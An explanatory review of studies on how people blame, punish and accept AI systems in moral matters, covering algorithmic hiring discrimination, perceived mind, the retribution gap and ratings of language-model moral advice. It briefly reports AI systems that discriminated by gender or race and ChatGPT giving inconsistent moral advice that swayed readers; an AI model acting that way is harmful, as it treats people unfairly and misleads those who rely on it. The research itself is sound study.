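People condemn discrimination partly for the prejudice behind it, and they are less likely to see prejudice in an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), participants read about a software company that hires almost no women. Either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm had systematically given female applicants lower scores. The table combines the first study, with 230 people, and the second, with 770.

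| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring was discriminatory (first study) | 89 | 80 |
| The human or algorithm was objective (first study) | 25 | 51 |
| Motivated by prejudice (second study) | 75 | 59 |
| Intended not to hire women (second study) | 75 | 54 |
| Moral outrage (second study) | 73 | 61 |

The difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. However, participants rated prejudice before outrage, which may have strengthened the link by encouraging them to think about motives. An average of 61 also means people were far from indifferent to what the algorithm did.

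The difference in outrage is well supported but probably modest. It was not significant in the first 240 people recruited for the second study (p = .098), so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to add participants. Five replications then found differences of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations for discrimination by race, age or gender. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in the UK, so it is probably the best estimate.

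The results fit those of Lima and colleagues. When an AI gave a discriminatory reason, their participants blamed the developer more but blamed the AI little or no more. People may look for prejudice in the humans behind an algorithm. Bigman and colleagues found more outrage when the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices.

Whether people blame an AI more or less than a human depends partly on which human excuse or fault they think it lacks. In a trolley problem, people don't expect a robot to find killing difficult, so it lacks an excuse that a human would have. A hiring algorithm that discriminates against women gets less blame than a human would because people don't think it dislikes women. This reasoning suggests that if Taylor's AI had treated women as less urgent, it would have caused less outrage than a nurse who did the same, even though the patients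 would have been just as badly off.

### Perceived mind and blame

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people who see more mind in an AI also blame it more. In the first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that tagged pictures of African Americans as gorillas. On average, they assigned 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

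Participants assigned about 4 more percentage points of blame to the AI for each extra point of perceived mind on a 7-point scale. Surprisingly, perceived experience predicted blame more strongly than perceived agency did. With the other dimension held constant, each extra point of experience went with 4.1 more percentage points of blame, compared with 1.0 for agency.

This finding doesn't fit the rule that responsibility follows agency and moral concern follows experience. Joo suggests that an agent may need to understand feelings to grasp what its actions do to others. Another possible explanation is the way agency and experience were measured. One of the two experience questions asked whether the AI had a personality, a trait that belonged almost equally to both dimensions in the 2007 survey, and none of the three agency questions asked about telling right from wrong. Experience ratings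 also averaged only 1.57, so the few people who gave higher ratings may have seen the AI as human-like in every way.

In two experiments, Joo made the AI seem more human. In the second study, some of the 163 participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and had a dog. In the third, some of the 101 participants read about Tony, an AI that could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. These descriptions increased both perceived agency and perceived experience, so the experiments can't show which of the two affected blame. The table compares the results with those for an AI described without human traits.

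| Party | Fault from 1 to 7, ordinary AI | Fault from 1 to 7, human-like AI | Share of responsibility, ordinary AI | Share of responsibility, human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 6% | 10% |
| AI management team | not asked | not asked | 31% | 30% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29% | 23% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11% | 11% |

The human-like AI received more blame in both experiments, but much less than any company or programmer. The evidence from the third study is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction. In the usual two-tailed tests, neither the AI's larger share of the blame nor the company's smaller share would have been statistically significant.

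### Whether blaming the AI protects people

In their 2019 paper, Bigman and colleagues warn that robots could shield companies and governments from responsibility. They argue that responsibility is often zero-sum, so when people assign more of it to whoever carried out the harm, they assign less to whoever directed it. On this view, West Medical could escape some of the blame for Taylor's death by pointing to its AI.

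Joo's results depend on how participants gave their answers. When they had to divide 100% of the responsibility, the company's share was lower for the human-like AI. When they rated each party separately, no one received less blame if the AI was human-like. The ratings for the programmer, company and government were slightly higher, but not significantly. Joo notes that an earlier study of blame for AI found a similar inconsistency between the two methods.

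A party's share of the blame can fall even if people blame that party as much as before. Suppose someone gives Taylor's AI 1 point of blame, the developer 4 and the hospital 5. The hospital's share is 50%. If the same person then gives the AI 3 points and changes nothing else, the hospital's share falls to about 42% (5 out of 12).

This arithmetic explains only a small part of the drop in the company's share in Joo's third study. If the other parties' shares had stayed in the same proportion to each other when the AI's share rose, the company's share would have fallen by about 1.4 percentage points, but it fell by 6.3. The rest of the drop may be real scapegoating or chance, and a sample of 101 is too small to distinguish the two.

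Lima and colleagues had participants rate each party separately and found no sign that blaming the AI reduced the blame given to others. People whose reasons held the AI responsible blamed the developer slightly more and the user about the same. But some people judge everyone more harshly than others do, which could hide a tendency to blame the developer less when blaming the AI more.

In contrast, Meier and colleagues found in their third study that more blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. The relationship between the parties may explain the different results. When a human and a machine work together, an accident may be the fault of either one, so evidence against one helps to clear the other. But a defect in Taylor's AI is also evidence that its developer did poor work, so people can consistently blame both.

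This suggests that a doctor who followed the AI's advice might gain more by blaming it than the company that built it would. The doctor could say that the AI gave bad advice, but a company that said so would have to explain why it had sold the system.

A company can also benefit when people blame its AI less. In the studies of hiring, people were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when an employee had. Bigman and colleagues attribute the weaker outrage to people not seeing the algorithm as prejudiced, so the company could be blamed less without blame shifting to the algorithm. But companies also received less credit when an algorithm, rather than employees, reduced gender inequality.

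Most of these studies were about AI systems with one narrow task, and Joo collected data in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. When an AI agent carries out a user's instructions, people can also blame the user, who chose the goal but may not have chosen the steps. Lima and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars which found that, after a crash, people hold the user more responsible if the car is only partly autonomous and blame the developer more if it is fully autonomous. If people judge AI agents the same way, greater autonomy would shift blame from users to the companies that build the agents, rather than protecting those companies as the zero-sum view predicts.

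## Why the denial of feeling affects punishment and moral decisions

Blaming a machine is easier than punishing it. A hospital can switch off an AI system that made a fatal mistake, but if the system feels nothing, it won't suffer. In the 2007 survey, people's judgments of who deserves punishment were linked to perceived agency rather than experience. But punishment usually works by hurting offenders or taking away something they value, so it seems to require experience as well. People also seem to want whoever makes a life-or-death decision to have some capacity to feel. Perceived experience may therefore matter for moral agents as well as for moral patients.

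### Wanting to punish a machine

For *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) had 3,315 Americans each read about an AI program, a robot or a human that caused harm in medicine or war. Participants thought the machines deserved some punishment (an average of 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.41 for humans), even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54 on the same scale, compared with 1.92 for humans). Those who judged a machine also said what they thought punishing it would achieve, and whether they would grant machines what legal punishment requires.

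| Opinion about AI systems and robots | Average, −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Punishment would achieve retribution | −0.89 |
| Punishment would deter them from future offences | −0.75 |
| They could learn from their wrongful actions | 0.55 |
| They should be allowed to hold assets | −0.96 |
| They should have some physical independence | −0.55 |

Participants wanted to punish machines but doubted that punishment would work. They also opposed letting machines own property or move freely, even though a court can't fine something that owns nothing or imprison something that was never free to move.

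This contradiction may partly reflect disagreement between participants. Answers about punishing machines were more spread out than if equal numbers had chosen each of the four options, so many participants must have wanted severe punishment and many none. Those who thought punishment would achieve retribution tended to want more punishment, but the correlation was only .28, too weak to divide participants neatly into those who believed in punishment and wanted it and those who did neither. Lima and colleagues conclude that most participants wanted to punish machines whether or not it would work.

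The researchers suggest that people may really want to reform the machine. However, participants who thought machines could learn from their mistakes did not want to punish them any more than other participants did (a correlation of −.02). It is also unclear what participants meant by "punishing" a program, which could mean correcting it, deleting it or just condemning what it did. The researchers did not ask whether machines can suffer, so their results don't show that the denial of feeling made people doubt retribution.

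### The retribution gap

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for the conflict between people's desire for retribution and the lack of anyone who deserves it. If a hospital's AI system makes a fatal error that even a careful developer could not have foreseen, the patient's family may want someone punished. But the developer did nothing wrong, and the system cannot be guilty.

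Danaher's argument is about guilt, and the inability to suffer is a separate obstacle to punishment. It would be cruel to punish a machine that could suffer but not understand what it had done, just as it would be cruel to punish an infant. A machine that understood perfectly but felt nothing could be guilty, but there would be no way to make it suffer for what it did. People mostly see AI as closer to the second machine, although Lima and colleagues' participants doubted that it was aware of its actions.

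Corporations don't feel anything either, yet courts punish them. A fine works because the company has money and its owners and managers care about losing it. An AI system has no money of its own, and anything a court took from it would come from its owner.

Not everyone thinks the gap is a serious problem. Lima and colleagues cite one critic who argues that people can learn to control their desire for retribution, and another who thinks the conflict is dangerous only if it destabilises legal and political institutions. Lawyers can also justify punishment on grounds other than retribution. *‘Hard AI Crime’*, a 2024 legal paper, argues that some advanced AI agents could plausibly meet the physical and mental requirements for a crime, but that guilt remains the main obstacle to punishing them. It turns to deterrence instead. Lima and colleagues' participants doubted that punishment would deter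 the machine, but it might still teach people that an act was wrong.

### Who may decide about life and death

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies that tested whether people object to machines making such decisions at all. In one scenario, a car has hit a child named Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants rated how acceptable it was for the doctor or the machine to make the decision, and in most of the studies they also rated its agency and experience.

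The last two columns of the table give estimates, from a mediation analysis, of how much each difference in perceived mind contributed to the gap between human and machine. These values are twice the published effects because the researchers coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1, which puts them two units apart.

| Decision | Machine acceptable, 1 to 5 | Human acceptable, 1 to 5 | Points of the gap linked to agency | Points of the gap linked to experience |
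|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | not measured | not measured |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Jason's operation, which kills him | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| The same strike, with no mention of compassion | 1.65 | 2.77 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Drone strike, good or bad outcome | 1.90 | 3.53 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
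| Jason's operation, which cures him | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.66 | 0.36, not significant |

Participants preferred the human every time, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Even Dr. Jones, the human doctor, scored below the midpoint of 3 when Jason died. In some studies, participants read that the machine totally lacked compassion, but leaving this out of the drone story hardly changed the result.

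Perceived deficits in both agency and experience helped explain the gap. Experience explained more of it in four of the six analyses, while agency explained more in the parole study and in the story where the operation cures Jason. The two parole figures are probably swapped, though, because the estimate for experience had the larger margin of error in all the other studies but has the smaller one here. The parole study may also have encouraged participants to think about feelings, since they were told that the victims' emotional testimony was important.

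The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly everyone gave the machines the lowest possible score for experience, so being a machine and being judged unable to feel almost always went together. The estimates for experience therefore depend mostly on participants who judged a human, because they differed in how much they thought the doctor or officer could feel.

Another experiment, with 485 people, provides better evidence. Everyone read about a human officer deciding on a risky drone strike. Bigman and Gray described him as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Participants found it more acceptable for him to make the decision when he was high in agency (3.27, compared with 2.71 when low) and when he was high in experience (3.24, compared with 2.76). The capacity to feel therefore mattered about as much as the capacity to think, which would be unexpected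 if people linked agency only with moral agents and experience only with moral patients.

People might want a decision-maker to have feelings because they think empathy helps someone understand what is at stake. The philosopher David Hume held that moral judgment requires sentiment as well as reason. But people expect a man to have feelings, and Gray and Wegner found that a man without them unsettles others. People may see an unfeeling colonel as callous or disturbed, though they expect a computer to lack feelings. The experiment shows that feeling matters when people judge a human, but it can't show that giving a machine feelings would make it acceptable.

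### What reduced the aversion

Bigman and Gray tested whether people would find a machine more acceptable as a moral decision-maker if it seemed to have feelings. They had 240 people listen to a recording of a machine called HealthComp, which either spoke expressively and described its emotions or spoke flatly and said it had none. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not significant. The researchers suspect that the machine's apparent feelings also made it seem uncanny, which cancelled out the benefit.

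The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. In the study where Jason dies, each additional point of perceived experience was associated with an increase of about 0.26 points in acceptability. At that rate, the expressive voice should have raised acceptability by about 0.2 points, but the margin of error was nearly 0.3. The result is compatible with perceived experience mattering as much as the earlier study suggested. The experiment also can't show what would happen if people believed that a machine could feel, because even the expressive HealthComp scored below 2 out of 5 for perceived experience.

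Greater expertise made people more likely to choose a machine when they compared it directly with a doctor. When 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and a machine called HealthComp, 7% chose the machine if both had a success rate of 75%, compared with 72% if the machine's rate was 95%. But when other participants rated only the doctor or only the machine, a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. They had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they could have worked out that the 95% machine was better. The choices and ratings may differ because someone can choose the machine to give the patient, Jason, a better chance of recovery and still think that a machine shouldn't be making the decision.

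Out of 100 people, 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation, 32 wanted him to decide without it, and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide alone.

Bigman and Gray did not include non-moral decisions, so they can't say whether the aversion is specific to morality. Their participants were all online workers in the United States and Canada judging a stranger's case.

### Robots that look human

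*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) offers little evidence that people find a robot more acceptable when it seems to have a mind, as would be expected if they object to machines for seeming to lack one. In the first study, 624 people saw a photograph of a human or one of four robots, rated its mind, and then judged its decisions in dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save several others.

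Participants credited the most human-like robot with nearly as much mind as the human, but they also found it the creepiest and, before it had made any decision, the least moral. They condemned the two creepiest robots more than the human or a more likeable robot for sacrificing someone, and approved of those two robots more for refusing. Adjusting for perceived mind hardly changed either difference, while adjusting for creepiness removed only the difference in condemnation.

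The evidence is modest, because both patterns were only just significant and Laakasuo had not predicted the second. In another study, 221 visitors to a Finnish library saw computer-generated faces, and the decision-maker's appearance had no significant effect. The mind scale also averaged pain, feelings, agency and consciousness, so adjusting for it can't show whether perceived feeling alone would have made a difference.

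People approved more of robots that refused to sacrifice someone, the opposite of the trolley results, in which they judged a robot more harshly for doing nothing. Laakasuo thinks the results differ because the decision-maker here is personally involved in the killing, rather than pulling a lever at a distance as in the trolley dilemmas.

Earlier research that Laakasuo reviews suggests that people don't object to all moral decisions by machines. Participants accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's. Yet they accepted both human and robot nurses disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. Perhaps people want whoever overrides or harms someone to be capable of feeling, but demand less of a machine that refrains from doing so.

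### Good advice and the authority to decide

In newer studies, people rate moral advice from language models highly, which seems to contradict this aversion. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

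Dillion and colleagues present their work as an extension of the Moral Turing Test, in which people judge moral statements without being told whether a human or a machine produced them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of humans on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. Participants gave these ratings without being told the source, and when the researchers then asked them to guess it, they did better than chance. The human texts came from undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that GPT-4's advantage came largely from its writing style.

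Ratings of anonymous texts can't show whether people would accept moral advice, or find it as helpful, if they knew it came from a machine. The autumn 2023 pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* also hid the source. Participants compared GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist with Appiah's. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, reports that the participants were ethics experts, business students and members of an online panel, and that those who saw both replies could not tell which came from the AI.

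Advice can also influence people who have given the adviser no authority. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023) reports that ChatGPT sometimes argued for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, and that its advice affected what readers thought. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and the adviser, so the result may not apply to people who read less carefully.

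In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people, mostly students in Malaysia, to imagine seeking advice from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on dilemmas about topics such as abortion, religion and relationships. Respondents who saw more agency in the chatbots also thought them more capable of telling right from wrong. With other impressions held constant, perceived morality was 0.28 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived agency. The corresponding figures were 0.20 for perceived intelligence and 0.21 for likeability.

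This supports the agency half of Bigman and Gray's explanation, although Liew and colleagues used "agency" to mean acting independently of programmers and owners. They left out perceived experience because people attribute so little of it to language models. Bigman and Gray's participants hesitated because of this perceived lack of experience, so Liew and colleagues' study can't show whether it still matters. The researchers also showed respondents no actual advice and did not ask whether they would let a chatbot decide anything.

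Bigman and Gray asked who should decide, while the newer studies mostly asked whose advice is better. This difference makes it unclear whether attitudes have changed. In 2018, 64 of 100 people already wanted the doctor to hear the machine's recommendation, so people can rate a chatbot's advice highly and still be averse to letting a machine decide. None of the newer studies repeated the choice between a doctor, a machine and a doctor advised by a machine, so they can't show whether more than 4 in 100 people would now let the machine decide alone.

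People may also want a human to decide because they can punish a human, a reason Bigman and Gray did not test. If Dr. Jones follows bad advice and Jason dies, Jason's parents can demand that the doctor lose his licence, but they can take little from HealthComp. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a named hospital director will personally answer for HealthComp's mistakes. If this made the machine more acceptable without making it seem any more able to feel, part of the aversion would come from the retribution gap rather than from a belief that moral judgment requires feeling.
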